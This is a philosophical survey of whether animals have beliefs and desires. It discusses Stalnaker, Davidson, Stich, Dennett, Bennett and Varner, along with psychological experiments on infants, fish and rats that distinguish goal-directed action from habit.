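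A believer divides possible situations into those it has ruled out and those it has left open. It believes a proposition if the proposition is true in every situation left open. Suppose a dog hears its master's voice from the kitchen. That rules out the situations in which its master is away and leaves two, one in which the door is locked and one in which it is unlocked. The dog now believes that its master is home, but has no belief about whether the door is locked. It then pushes the door, which doesn't move. That rules out the situation in which the door is unlocked, so the dog believes that the door is locked, that its master is home, and that both are true, without having to derive any of these beliefs from the others.

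The dog doesn't look at a table, so something else must make A the situation it has left open. Stalnaker explained belief and desire together, in terms of what a creature is disposed to do. Roughly, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. Suppose the dog wants to be with its master. In C, pushing the door would get it what it wants. In A, it would do better to bark at the door until he opens it, and in B or D, to wait by the gate. If the dog tries the door, then stands there and barks, its behavior fits A. A single bark is weak evidence, since the dog might bark at doors out of habit. But Stalnaker's account explains what it would be for the dog to believe that the door is locked, without requiring the dog to have a sentence.

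The dissertation *Thoughts Animals Can Think* (2001) argues that animal belief is far more plausible on this kind of account than on theories that give propositions the structure of language.

Because Stalnaker treats propositions as sets of possible situations, he cannot distinguish beliefs that are true in exactly the same situations. This seems harmless for "The door is locked" and "It is not the case that the door is not locked", but mathematical beliefs are a worse problem. Every mathematical truth holds in every possible situation, so all of them are the same proposition, the full set. Anyone who believes anything believes that proposition, so a dog that has any beliefs believes every theorem of arithmetic.

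*What Is Computational Psychology?* (1984) explains why this doesn't suit human beings. An ideal computer would instantly detect when two of its beliefs were true in the same situations, and the two beliefs would merge into one. People work out these equivalences slowly and make mistakes, so they can hold both beliefs without realizing it. The paper concludes that we must allow many representations of the same state of affairs.

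Stalnaker can handle some of the cases that made sentences attractive as objects of belief. In the situations that Ralph leaves open, the man in the brown hat and the man at the beach are different people, and Ralph would rule these situations out if he learned that both men are Ortcutt. Someone who doesn't know that Hesperus is Phosphorus likewise leaves open situations in which people see one heavenly body in the evening and another in the morning. For mathematics, Stalnaker suggested that a person learns a fact about language, namely that a certain sentence expresses the proposition that is true in every possible situation. That may describe a student who is puzzled by the notation, but it is a strange description of a mathematician who understands every word of a conjecture and spends years trying to find out whether it is true.

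*Thoughts Animals Can Think* prefers a theory by Jon Barwise and John Perry, which uses limited situations instead of whole worlds. "The door is locked" and "The door is locked and the cat is either asleep or not asleep" are true in the same worlds. But a situation that includes only the door can settle the first sentence without settling whether the cat is asleep, so Barwise and Perry can give the two sentences different contents.

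To describe human thought properly, we probably need some such refinement, or an account of how people represent what they believe. This matters less for the dog. Its behavior gives us reason to distinguish a belief that the door is locked from a belief that it is unlocked, but hardly any reason to distinguish a belief that the door is locked from a belief that it is not unlocked.

### Reporting a belief and having one

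Frey was right that it is absurd to think a cat has beliefs about English sentences. But when someone says that the cat believes that the door is locked, she chooses the sentence to tell other English speakers about the cat. Similarly, there were no clocks when Quine's prehistoric current flowed, and a stone can weigh five kilograms without having anything to do with the number five. We need a sentence to *report* a belief, but it doesn't follow that the believer must be related to that sentence or any other. The absurdity Frey noticed is a reason to reject his reading of the report, and it leaves open whether the cat believes that the door is locked.

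Frey's premise is true of some beliefs. Nobody can believe that a sentence contains a spelling mistake without knowing something about written language. Other beliefs may depend on language less directly. It is hard to imagine a creature without words or symbols believing that there are infinitely many prime numbers, or that a contract expires in fifty-four days, and even Stalnaker had to bring in sentences to explain what people learn in mathematics. Frey could reasonably conclude that a dog has no such beliefs, and no desires that depend on them. To show that the dog does not want its dinner, he would have to show that even expecting food in the bowl requires a sentence, and neither his examples nor the best arguments for sentences give us a reason to think it does.

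## Whether a believer must understand that beliefs can be false

Frey also argued that a believer must be able to tell true beliefs from false ones. He took sentences to be the things that are true or false, so his argument depends on his premise that every belief is about a sentence. Davidson reached a similar conclusion without that premise in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and developed his argument in "Rational Animals" (1982).

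In the earlier paper, Davidson saw no good reason to define believing that snow is white as being disposed to say so sincerely in suitable circumstances, which would mean that only speakers have beliefs. He granted that, for all this definition shows, a creature without language might be in the same state as someone who could honestly assert "Snow is white". He also allowed that people have thoughts for which they lack the words. But he claimed that a creature cannot have any thoughts at all unless it can interpret what others say.

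### From belief to language

Roskies (2015), in *Davidson on Believers*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. A creature that has any propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has language.

If these premises are all true, a creature without language has no beliefs or desires. Davidson supported the first premise with the example of a gun. Someone who is glad that the gun is loaded must believe that it is, and even someone who wonders whether it is loaded must believe that a gun is a weapon. Theories of desire that don't mention belief conflict with this premise, but most of the dispute has been about the concept of belief. For Davidson, having that concept means understanding that one's beliefs can be false.

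Davidson argued from surprise that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. Suppose a man believes that there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud noise could startle him even if he had no beliefs, but Davidson thought that to be surprised, he must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. He then realizes that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson thought that having one belief requires having many, and that nobody could have so many without being open to surprises of this kind. He didn't think that every belief comes with another belief about it.

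Davidson thought that the concept of belief requires language because we understand what belief is only through its role in interpreting what people say. Suppose a girl points at a fox and says "dog". Her father may decide that she uses the word for foxes too, in which case what she said is true, or that she means by it what he means and has mistaken the fox for a dog. To consider the second possibility, he needs the idea that someone can hold a sentence true when it is false.

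In 1982 Davidson added *triangulation*, in which two creatures respond to the same object and to each other's responses. Murphy's course notes *Donald Davidson* illustrate this with two monkeys of a species that screams at lions. Each monkey learns to react to the other's scream as it would to a lion, for example by climbing a tree. Then a lion turns up in poor light, and one monkey reacts as if it were a gazelle. The other monkey can see both the lion and the wrong reaction, so it has an example of a mistake. A monkey living alone could make the same mistake and suffer for it, but Davidson thought it could never have the idea that it was mistaken.

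Davidson admitted that he could not prove that communication is the only way to get the idea of objective truth, but he offered an analogy. A woman bolted to the ground can tell which direction a tree is in but not how far away it is, because she cannot look at it from a second position. He thought that having another creature to talk to gives her something like that second position, and with it the idea that things are a certain way whatever she believes about them.

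### Being wrong without the idea of being wrong

Beliefs can be false, but it doesn't follow that believers understand this. A map can show a river in the wrong place, though it has no concept of error. Davidson needs a reason to think that a believer must have one.

Murphy gives the example of the hammer orchid, whose lip resembles a female wasp. Male wasps try to mate with it and carry off its pollen. The wasp has made a mistake if it was trying to produce offspring, but not if it was only trying to copulate, and Murphy thinks that for the wasp there is no difference between these aims. On this view, the wasp has no false belief because it has no beliefs at all.

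That is a fair reason to doubt that the wasp believes it has found a female. But the doubt arises because we can't tell what the wasp was after, and an animal can make its goal clear without having a concept of error. Suppose a dog goes to its bowl at dinner time, finds it empty, sniffs around it and then scratches at the cupboard where its owner keeps the food. There is little doubt that the dog was after food and expected to find it in the bowl.

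The argument from surprise has a similar weakness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Searle, Michael Tye and Carruthers all hold that a creature can revise its beliefs in response to what it perceives without being aware of doing so. On Carruthers's account of the coin case, some mechanism in the man's head detects a conflict between two contents, that there is a coin in his pocket and that there isn't. It doesn't need the information that he *believes* either of them. The conflict widens his eyes, releases chemicals that make him more alert, and turns his attention to the empty pocket. His surprise consists in his awareness of these changes.

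Davidson could answer that Carruthers has described a man who is startled, not surprised. But if so, it is unclear why every believer must be capable of surprise. If the empty bowl merely startles the dog, the dog still had a wrong expectation and gave it up. Couto (2022), who defends Davidson in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, notes that Davidson seems to have dropped surprise in later papers and relied directly on the concept of belief. This protects him from objections about surprise, but it removes his main argument that believers need the concept of belief.

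Roskies argues that having beliefs about one's own beliefs already requires the ability to believe things, so that ability seems more basic. Davidson can coherently reply that beliefs and the concept of belief are acquired together, just as nobody could buy anything before somebody could sell. But buying requires selling because every purchase is a sale, and a dog's expectation of food does not seem to be, or to include, any thought about expectations.

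### What children understand about false beliefs

Psychologists have tested when children acquire the concept of belief, and Roskies uses their results against Davidson. In the best-known kind of test, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983, children hear about a boy who puts chocolate in one cupboard and goes out. While he is away, his mother moves it to another. The children then have to point to where he will look for it. A child who understands that the boy has a false belief should point to the first cupboard. Wimmer and Perner used two such stories, and none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the correct place in both, compared with 57 percent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of the six- to nine-year-olds.

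Children of two and three readily tell people what they want and think. Roskies gives the example "I think the ball is under the bed". If having the concept of belief means being able to pass a false-belief test, then a child can say this and mean it before she has the concept, so believers don't need the concept of belief.

Other psychologists think that children understand false beliefs much earlier and fail the standard test because it demands too much language or self-control. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported an experiment with fifteen-month-olds that required no speech. The infants watched a woman hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some conditions the toy then moved to the other box without her seeing. Infants in those conditions looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy than if she reached into the box where she had left it. Infants tend to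 look longer at events they don't expect, so these infants apparently expected her to act on her false belief. Roskies argues from this evidence that the concept of belief does not require language, since fifteen-month-olds have very little. So whichever group of psychologists is right, one of Davidson's premises is false.

The infant experiments count less against Davidson than this suggests. Perner and Ted Ruffman replied to the 2005 experiment that the infants may simply have learned that people look for things where they last saw them. An infant could expect this without having any idea of what the woman believes. Other laboratories have had mixed success repeating such results, and Roskies accepts that the infants may attribute only something simpler than full beliefs. If so, and if the standard test also underestimates children of two and three, then children may acquire the concept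 of belief at about the time they learn to talk, which would fit Davidson's view. The experiments neither establish this nor rule it out.

Davidson may also have had a less demanding concept in mind, since he described having it as grasping the difference between how things are and how one takes them to be. Roskies thinks even younger infants grasp this difference, and cites Karen Wynn's 1992 experiments. Wynn showed five-month-olds a toy, put it behind a screen, then put a second toy there while they watched. When she lowered the screen, the infants looked longer if there was only one toy than if there were two. Nonhuman primates also look longer when something violates their expectations.

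According to Roskies, an infant who does this represents what should be behind the screen, registers that the scene doesn't match, and trusts what she sees over what she expected. Roskies thinks this amounts to recognizing that beliefs can be false. That goes too far, because the mechanism Carruthers describes could do all of it without any concept of belief. But the experiments are still a problem for Davidson. If these infants show surprise in his sense, they have the concept of belief long before they have language. If they don't, they still have expectations that turn out to be wrong, and he needs some other reason to deny that these are beliefs.

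### Triangulation without speech

Even if every believer did need the concept of belief, Davidson would still have to show that only language can supply it. Roskies points out that triangulation doesn't seem to require speech, since two creatures can respond to the same object and to each other by looking, pointing or moving. Murphy's monkeys don't speak either, although Murphy suggests that by reacting to each other's mistakes they would be developing a way to enforce the rules of a language. Roskies also doubts that triangulation could be the source of the idea of an objective world, because to use another creature as a second point of view, I must already take it to exist outside my own mind.

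The Internet Encyclopedia reports a different objection from Robert Lurz. Davidson thought that triangulating involves attributing beliefs to others, and that attributing beliefs requires language because behavior without speech is not good enough evidence of what a creature believes. Lurz replied that people attribute beliefs to dogs all the time, even if Davidson is right that the evidence doesn't justify it. An animal could likewise attribute beliefs to another animal, justifiably or not, and triangulation requires only the ability to do so.

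It is uncertain whether any animal does this. Roskies cites a study in which a subordinate chimpanzee went for food near a dominant chimpanzee only when the dominant one couldn't see the food. This suggests that chimpanzees keep track of what others can see, but it doesn't show that they keep track of what others falsely believe. Roskies knew of no compelling evidence that nonhuman animals attribute beliefs as such, and accepted that doing so might require language or something close to it. Lurz's point is therefore a good objection to Davidson's reasoning, but it isn't evidence that animals have the concept of belief.

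### Correcting an error and recognizing one

Defenders of Davidson can accept that animals change their behavior when it fails but deny that this amounts to recognizing a mistake. Couto discusses young vervet monkeys, which often give predator alarm calls at the wrong things but improve after adults seem to correct them. She argues that the adults may only be reacting to what they hear, and the young only acquiring new habits. She distinguishes behaving in accordance with a rule from following one, which involves knowing that the rule exists and that one could break it. Davidson made the same point about toilet training a child or a dog, which he compared to "fixing a bathtub so it will not overflow". In both cases, the behavior changes without any understanding that the earlier behavior was incorrect.

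Davidson was right that correcting behavior doesn't by itself teach anyone the concept of a mistake. But some behavior without language is very unlike that of an object that has merely been repaired. The philosopher Donald Weiss imagined Arthur, an intelligent creature from another planet who hatches alone on earth and never learns a language. Arthur heats an unfamiliar metal and finds that he cannot hammer it into shape. He tries again more carefully, fails again, paces about, and sits still for fifteen minutes. Then he leaps up, builds a much bigger fire, and succeeds. Weiss took this as strong evidence that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson objected to Weiss's description of the scene, but he agreed that *if* Arthur was surprised, he had reflective thoughts.

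Arthur could have solved his problem by thinking only about metal and fire, without thinking that any of his beliefs was false. When the metal didn't soften as he expected, he worked out that it might need more heat. So the story is weaker evidence that Arthur has the concept of belief than Weiss supposed. But it is excellent evidence that he has beliefs, which is a problem for Davidson, who held that nobody could have beliefs without the concept of belief.

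Couto reads Davidson as a skeptic, who thought that explaining a speechless creature's behavior by its beliefs may be useful but can never establish that it has any. As evidence she quotes his remark in "Thought and Talk" that what he has outlined is "not an argument, but a proposal". In context, however, that remark is about defining belief as a disposition to speak, a definition he rejected. In 1982 he concluded that only creatures that communicate have propositional attitudes. The skeptical view is easier to defend but much weaker, because it allows that the dog might believe there is food in its bowl.

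Couto says that without the ability to recognize one's own errors, there are no grounds for treating behavior as intentional rather than as a mere reaction to a stimulus. Plants and heat-seeking missiles also respond differently to different things. Unlike them, a dog at dinner time can give up on its bowl and try the cupboard because food might be there instead. We can explain this by what the dog wants and expects, without mentioning any thought about having been wrong.

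## Belief and desire as states defined by what they do

When a dog finds its bowl empty and tries the cupboard, we can explain its behavior by saying that it wants food, expected some in the bowl, and now thinks there may be some in the cupboard. We constantly explain people's behavior this way too. In the first part of *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, Stich described how such explanations work and argued that they apply to animals for the same reasons they apply to people. He then gave an opposing argument, based on the difficulty of saying what an animal believes.

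### Stich's case for animal beliefs

Stich treated everyday psychology as an informal theory in which beliefs and desires are functional states. He assumed that each particular belief is a physical state of the believer, but not that everyone who shares a belief is in the same kind of physical state.

Deprivation and pain produce some desires directly. Others come from a desire together with a belief, as when a hungry dog wants to go into the next room because it believes there is a bone there. But the dog won't want to go if it also believes it would get a severe shock in that room. Stich added that the dog might also fail to form the desire because it is rather stupid or has forgotten the bone. So the theory describes what normally happens and allows for exceptions.

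Beliefs come mostly from perception and inference. If a dog is paying attention and has a clear view while its master puts a bone in its dish, it will normally come to believe that the bone is there. Perception also removes beliefs, as when the dog sees its master take the bone away. Stich illustrated inference with a dog called Fido, who believes that if he scratches at the door, his master will open it, and that if the door is open, he can reach a bone. Fido may infer that he can reach the bone by scratching at the door. Stich didn't think that animals or people make every valid inference available to them, or that all their inferences are valid.

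Fido wants his master to open the door. Together with his beliefs, this desire leads to more specific ones, until he wants to move his paw in a particular way now. If he wants nothing incompatible with that, he moves it. Everyday psychology includes almost nothing about how the brain turns this last desire into a movement.

Stich argued that our reason for thinking that people have beliefs and desires applies to dogs too. When the man eating potato chips goes to get a beer, the only plausible explanation is that he wanted one and believed there was one in the refrigerator. When a dog goes to get something it likes, the only plausible explanation is of the same kind. Scientists might discover a better theory of dogs that doesn't involve beliefs or desires. But dogs and people share ancestors and behave alike in many ways, so Stich thought it would be remarkable if such a theory worked for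 dogs and nobody could adapt it to people. He concluded that if humans have beliefs, so do animals.

Someone who thinks that nobody has beliefs could accept this conclusion, because it is conditional. For everyone else, the weak point is the assumption that similar behavior has similar causes. Perhaps a man goes to the refrigerator because of what he believes, while a dog goes to its bowl out of habit. Their similar behavior doesn't rule this out, because a man can also go to the refrigerator out of habit. We need evidence that the dog's behavior depends on what it expects and wants, and psychologists have found ways to get such evidence from rats.

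### A four-clause theory of Fido

A functional definition of belief looks circular, because beliefs and desires lead to action only in combination. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey devised a way around this kind of problem in 1929, and Lewis, who gave the example of the bicycle lock, developed it into a general method of definition in the early 1970s. The method starts from a theory that uses the words we want to define. Here is a very small theory of Fido:

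1. Seeing his master put a bone behind the door causes Fido to believe that there is a bone behind the door.
2. Going without food causes Fido to desire a bone.
3. Believing that there is a bone behind the door and desiring a bone together cause Fido to desire that the door be open.
4. Desiring that the door be open causes Fido to scratch at it.

The next step is to replace each phrase about believing or desiring with a variable:

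1. Seeing his master put a bone behind the door causes Fido to be in state X.
2. Going without food causes Fido to be in state Y.
3. Being in X and being in Y together cause Fido to be in state Z.
4. Being in Z causes Fido to scratch at the door.

Let T(X, Y, Z) stand for all four of these clauses together. We can then define Fido's belief as follows:

Fido believes that there is a bone behind the door if and only if there are states X, Y and Z such that T(X, Y, Z), and Fido is in X.

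We define Fido's desire for a bone by replacing "Fido is in X" with "Fido is in Y", and his desire that the door be open by replacing it with "Fido is in Z". None of the definitions contains the words "believe" or "desire", so they are not circular. They do contain "seeing", which a strict functionalist could replace with a description of light reaching Fido's eyes.

These definitions also capture part of the difference in direction of fit. If Fido watches his master take the bone away, he normally stops being in X but is still in Y, because he is still hungry. Adding this as a clause would help distinguish his belief from his desire without first defining either one. For Lewis, it was enough that some states come close to fitting the theory, so a dog that sometimes forgets about the bone can still have beliefs.

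The definition doesn't require X to be a sentence. Frey's premise that a believer must hold a sentence true would add a requirement, and we would need a reason to accept it.

Four clauses are far too few, though. Suppose a machine has a camera that closes one switch when it detects a bone behind a door, and a timer that closes another after eight hours. When both switches are closed, a motor rubs a brush against the door. If we count the camera as seeing and the eight hours as going without food, this machine fits the theory as well as Fido does. But we could add that Fido tries the window if the door stays shut, that he ignores the bone if he is full, and that he stays away if he expects a shock. Each added clause makes it harder for a simple machine to fit the theory.

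### Roles from common sense and roles from science

Functionalists disagree about where the clauses should come from. Lewis took them from common sense, which he saw as a set of platitudes that nearly everyone accepts, such as that people tend to believe what they see. On this view, called *analytic functionalism*, the platitudes determine what the word "belief" means. Others take the clauses from scientific psychology, reasoning that psychologists could discover what belief is, just as chemists discovered what water is. Ned Block called this view *psychofunctionalism*.

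A scientific theory of belief would include details that most people have never heard of, such as how many items believers can keep in mind at once and which mistakes they tend to make. It might also describe the roles of belief and desire differently. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) describes belief-like representations as defining which states of the world are most probable, and desire-like ones as defining which are most valuable.

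Block thought both versions of functionalism had problems. Common-sense roles are so undemanding that things without minds might fill them. Scientific roles have the opposite problem if psychologists base them on human beings. A Martian whose memory worked differently from ours would then have no beliefs, even if it argued, planned and kept promises as we do. The same could be true of a dog. Psychologists can avoid this result by including only what different believers have in common, but then they need to decide who the believers are, probably by using common sense.

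Stich drew on both sources, taking his account of what beliefs do from common sense and leaving it to science to discover whether anything in animals does this. He expected a mature theory to be much more detailed than common sense and to contradict it on some points. He thought animals have beliefs if the best theory of their behavior mostly elaborates the everyday one. This standard is vague but seems right, since a theory can show that many of our beliefs about something are false without showing that it doesn't exist, as astronomy did with the stars.

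Functionalists also disagree about whether a belief is the state that fills a certain role or the condition of having some state that fills it. Lewis identified Fido's belief with whatever state of Fido's brain fills the belief's role, so the same belief could be one physical state in Fido and a different one in a Martian. Others say that Fido and the Martian share a single state, that of having some state that fills the role. Both sides agree about which creatures have beliefs.

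### Dennett's interpretationism

Daniel Dennett proposed a view that doesn't require anything in Fido's brain to correspond to X, Y or Z. To predict what a system will do, we can work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs, and then expect it to do whatever makes sense in light of both. Dennett called this taking the *intentional stance*. People do this when they play against a chess computer and expect it to make its best move, though they know nothing about its program. Dennett held that a system has beliefs if this method reliably predicts a great deal of its behavior. Philosophers call this kind of view *interpretationism*.

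Block described a machine for which the two approaches give different answers. It stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could say to it in a conversation, and it looks up each reply. The machine would talk as sensibly as a person, so an interpretationist has some reason to say that it has beliefs. A functionalist can deny this, because the machine has no states that combine to produce new ones, as Fido's belief and desire combine to make him want the door open. Nobody could build a machine large enough to store all those replies, so the case is no practical problem for Dennett. But it shows that functionalism is a claim about the causes of behavior, while interpretationism is mostly a claim about its pattern.

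Almost any behavior fits many combinations of belief and desire, so interpretation may seem too easy. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, gives the example of an animal that climbs a tree. It may have wanted food and thought the top of the tree was edible, or wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire up there. If we can choose a new pair for each thing the animal does, we can explain any behavior after the fact without being able to predict it.

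Bennett's solution is to connect beliefs to what the animal can perceive, and to assume that its basic desires change only slowly or for reasons we can observe. An animal that has just eaten its fill may suddenly stop wanting food, but we can see why. If we say the animal climbed because it thought there was a fire, we should be able to say what it saw or smelled that made it think so, and expect it to approach other fires when it is cold. This makes most of the silly explanations easy to rule out. Bennett agrees with Dennett that two somewhat different accounts of an animal's mind might fit everything equally well, with no fact about which is correct. Even then, it can still be clear that the animal was after food.

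### Is a thermostat a believer?

Dennett was willing to take the intentional stance toward a thermostat. From that stance, it closes its switch because it "wants" the room to be warmer and "thinks" that closing the switch will make it so. Many philosophers see this as a good reason to reject his view. Functionalists face a similar objection, since a thermostat's states also have causes and effects.

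An inner state needs more than causes and effects to count as a belief or desire, however. Block described a vending machine that sells a Coke for a dime in one state and for a nickel in another, and he treated the second state as a crude analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, objects that the machine never does anything because it "thinks" that doing so will bring it a nickel. The thermostat is a better example because it at least does what tends to bring about a certain result.

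Bennett denies that a thermostat really has beliefs and desires, because we can explain everything it does more simply. Its switch closes when the room cools to 66 degrees and opens when the room warms to 70. Once we know this, we gain nothing by adding that it wants the room to be close to 68. By contrast, an animal looking for food may run, climb, dig or lie still, depending on what it sees, hears and smells. In each case it does something that seems likely to get it food, but no single mechanical rule covers all the cases. We can therefore predict that a dog will go after a rabbit somehow, even when we can't predict which way it will run. Bennett requires that some of a system's behavior fall under one explanation in terms of belief and desire but not under any one mechanical rule. He calls this the *unity condition*.

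A chameleon that catches flies with its tongue seems to want them, but Bennett thinks most people would say "Oh, so that's all it was!" if they learned that one simple mechanism connects the fly's position to the tongue's direction. Christopher Peacocke objects that a creature might really want flies and have only one way of catching them. Bennett answers that if one kind of movement follows one kind of stimulus, there is little intuitive support for saying that thoughts guide the creature. A creature that catches flies in only one way but finds them by many different signs does meet his condition.

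This seems a good answer to the thermostat objection, and it deals with the bone-detecting machine too. It doesn't draw a sharp line between systems that have beliefs and systems that don't, and Bennett doesn't want one. He thinks that the more different mechanisms lie behind the pattern, the more appropriate it is to say that the system has beliefs. Dennett likewise imagined giving a thermostat more and more ways of detecting cold and heating the house, until it no longer seemed silly to say that it had beliefs about the house.

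Other philosophers have proposed that a believer must be able to learn or adapt. Saidel (2012), in *Attributing mental representations to animals*, argues that beliefs and desires explain an animal's goal-directed behavior when the animal can learn in relation to that goal. In *Animals and Rational Agency*, Carruthers gives the example of the *Sphex* wasp, which leaves a paralyzed cricket outside her burrow while she goes in, apparently to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket slightly, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to check again, and she may do this dozens of times. Some wasps give up the routine after a few rounds, so the case is less clear-cut than philosophers usually suggest. But a wasp that kept repeating the routine would not be adjusting her behavior to what she had just found out.

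### Varner's three conditions for desire

Gary Varner, a philosopher who worked on animal and environmental ethics, proposed a stricter test in his book *In Nature's Interests?* (1998). On his account, a creature desires something if:

1. it is disposed to pursue the thing;
2. it pursues the thing as it does because it has engaged in practical reasoning, which draws on beliefs about how to get it; and
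3. this reasoning is at least potentially conscious.

A thermostat arguably meets the condition about pursuit but not the one about reasoning. Practical reasoning can be simple. According to Carruthers, a creature reasons practically when it wants something, believes that a certain action will get it, and decides to act for that reason, and none of this has to be conscious. He thinks a dog reasons this way when it wants a ball on a table and jumps on a chair to reach it. A machine that sorts potatoes by weight does not reason this way, and a pigeon that has learned to peck at pictures of triangles may not either, if that is all it can do with triangles.

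Varner's condition about consciousness makes sense because he wanted to know which creatures have desires that matter morally. But explaining what a creature does doesn't require it, so a functionalist who only wants to know whether a dog desires a bone can leave it out. The condition about reasoning is more important here because it distinguishes a desire from a mere tendency. To determine which animals reason in this way, Varner relied partly on experiments by the psychologist M. E. Bitterman.

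### Bitterman's experiments

Bitterman gave different species similar learning problems. In one kind, an animal chooses between red and green, with red rewarded on a random 70 percent of trials and green on the other 30 percent. Bitterman (1975), in *The Comparative Analysis of Learning*, reported that goldfish typically came to choose red about 70 percent of the time, a pattern known as *probability matching*. When he changed the odds to 50:50, their choices changed to match. Monkeys, and usually rats, tended to *maximize* instead, nearly always choosing the color that was rewarded more often.

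An animal that always chooses red is right 70 percent of the time. An animal that matches chooses red on 70 percent of trials and is right on 70 percent of those, and it chooses green on 30 percent of trials and is right on 30 percent of those:

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

So it is right only 58 percent of the time. An animal that chooses red with probability *q* is right with probability 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q*. This is highest when *q* is 1, so an animal that wants to be right as often as possible should always choose red.

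In the other kind of problem, the experimenter keeps reversing which color brings a reward. After a number of reversals, rats get faster at switching, as if they had learned that when one color stops bringing a reward, the other will start. Bitterman's early experiments found no such improvement in fish. Varner took results like these as evidence that mammals and birds form and test hypotheses about how to get what they want. He concluded that mammals and birds have desires, that fish probably do not, and that reptiles are a doubtful case.

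Probability matching is weak evidence that fish lack desires. In Bitterman's procedure, an animal that chose wrongly could correct itself, so every trial ended with food. The fish that matched were right less often on their first choice but did not go hungry. People also match in many guessing games, often because they are looking for a pattern, and nobody infers that they don't want to win. Bitterman wrote that matching in fish "may come and go" with seemingly minor changes in procedure. He also admitted that nobody knew how to make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or how to compare the value of food pellets to a rat with that of worms to a goldfish.

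Another experiment he described bears more directly on expectation. Rats ran a maze for bran mash, which they liked, and after nine trials the experimenter switched them to sunflower seeds. They then made more errors than rats that had received sunflower seeds from the start, apparently because they had expected something better. When Bitterman's group switched goldfish from forty worms to four, the fish kept striking the target as fast as before. That looks like a real difference between the species, though under some conditions rats don't show the effect either.

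The generalization that fish don't improve over repeated reversals has held up fairly well. In *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning test*, Boussard, Buechel and colleagues (2020) trained 96 guppies to find a brine shrimp under either a red or a yellow disc. By the last day of initial training, the fish were right on more than 90 percent of trials. The experimenters then reversed the colors ten times, with thirty trials each time, and the guppies got worse, choosing correctly only about 65 percent of the time on the last day of the final reversal. Most of the earlier fish studies that Boussard and colleagues reviewed had also found no improvement.

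Some studies did find improvement, including one on goldfish that Bitterman himself published with two colleagues in 1973, long before Varner's book. In *Environmental enrichment improves cognitive flexibility in rainbow trout*, three trout needed an average of 97 trials to learn the first reversal and 29 to learn the third. With three fish, this shows only that such improvement is possible. Fish can also do well on a single reversal. In *Adult Cleaner Wrasse Outperform Capuchin Monkeys, Chimpanzees and Orang-utans*, the animals had to learn which of two plates to eat from first, and then the plates switched roles. All six adult wrasse learned the reversal within ten sessions, as did seven of eight capuchins, but only one of three orangutans and neither of two chimpanzees did.

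It would be absurd to conclude that the chimpanzees had no desires. The task suits wrasse, which in the wild have to decide which fish to clean first. So an animal may fail at a learning problem because the problem is unlike anything it normally faces, or because it doesn't learn general rules easily. A guppy might want the shrimp very much and, after the tenth reversal, not know where to look. Success on these problems gives us some reason to think that an animal reasons about how to get food. But Varner's conclusion about fish went beyond his evidence, because failure gives us little reason to think that an animal doesn't want food.

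### Acting for a goal and acting from habit

A rat may press a lever because it wants food pellets and has learned that pressing produces them. But the pellets may instead have strengthened a connection between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat presses whenever it sees the lever, whether or not it wants pellets. Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for telling these cases apart. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behavior, summarizes them as evidence that the animal knows how its behavior is related to the outcome and evidence that it wants that outcome.

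Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to test for both. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Then, without the lever, they gave half the rats an aversion to the food they had worked for and the other half an aversion to the other food. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. Finally, they returned the rats to the lever but delivered no food. The rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

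Because pressing the lever produced no food during the test, the rats couldn't learn then that it now led to something nasty. They had never pressed the lever for food they disliked, so they had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food. Illness in general cannot explain the difference, because the rats with an aversion to the free food had also been ill. A mere connection between seeing the lever and pressing it can't explain it either, because that connection includes nothing about the food.

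Rats do not always pass this test. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) describes a second experiment by Adams, who trained some rats for 100 food-rewarded lever presses and others for 500, then gave them an aversion to the food. In the test, the rats with less training pressed less than rats that still liked the food, but those with more training pressed just as often, so their pressing had become a habit.

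*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* reports a particularly clear case of habit. After experimenters gave rats an aversion to the food they had earned by pressing a lever, the rats went to the food tray less often but pressed the lever as much as before. They evidently no longer wanted the food, but someone who watched only the lever might have said they wanted it as much as ever.

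Whether rats stay sensitive to an outcome's value depends on more than the amount of training. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, the appearance of the lever marked the start of each trial. After one session, the rats pressed less for food they had already eaten their fill of, but they rapidly lost this sensitivity with further training. By contrast, rats that can choose between actions with different outcomes tend to remain sensitive. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* describes rats that still pressed less for alcohol after drinking it beforehand, even after at least 100 training sessions.

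Klossek and colleagues found the same effect of choice in 42 children aged three and four. The children touched two butterflies on a screen, each of which played clips from a different cartoon. Half of the children could always choose between the butterflies, while the others saw only one at a time. The experimenters then played clips from one cartoon over and over until it was presumably boring, and gave the children a minute with both butterflies, which no longer played clips. The children who had trained with a choice mostly touched the butterfly for the other cartoon, while the others touched both about equally.

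All these children were old enough to talk, but half of them still acted out of habit, and rats can act for a goal although they cannot talk. This supports Stich's comparison between animals and people more strongly than a general resemblance would, because the same test separates goal-directed action from habit in both, and similar training conditions favor one or the other.

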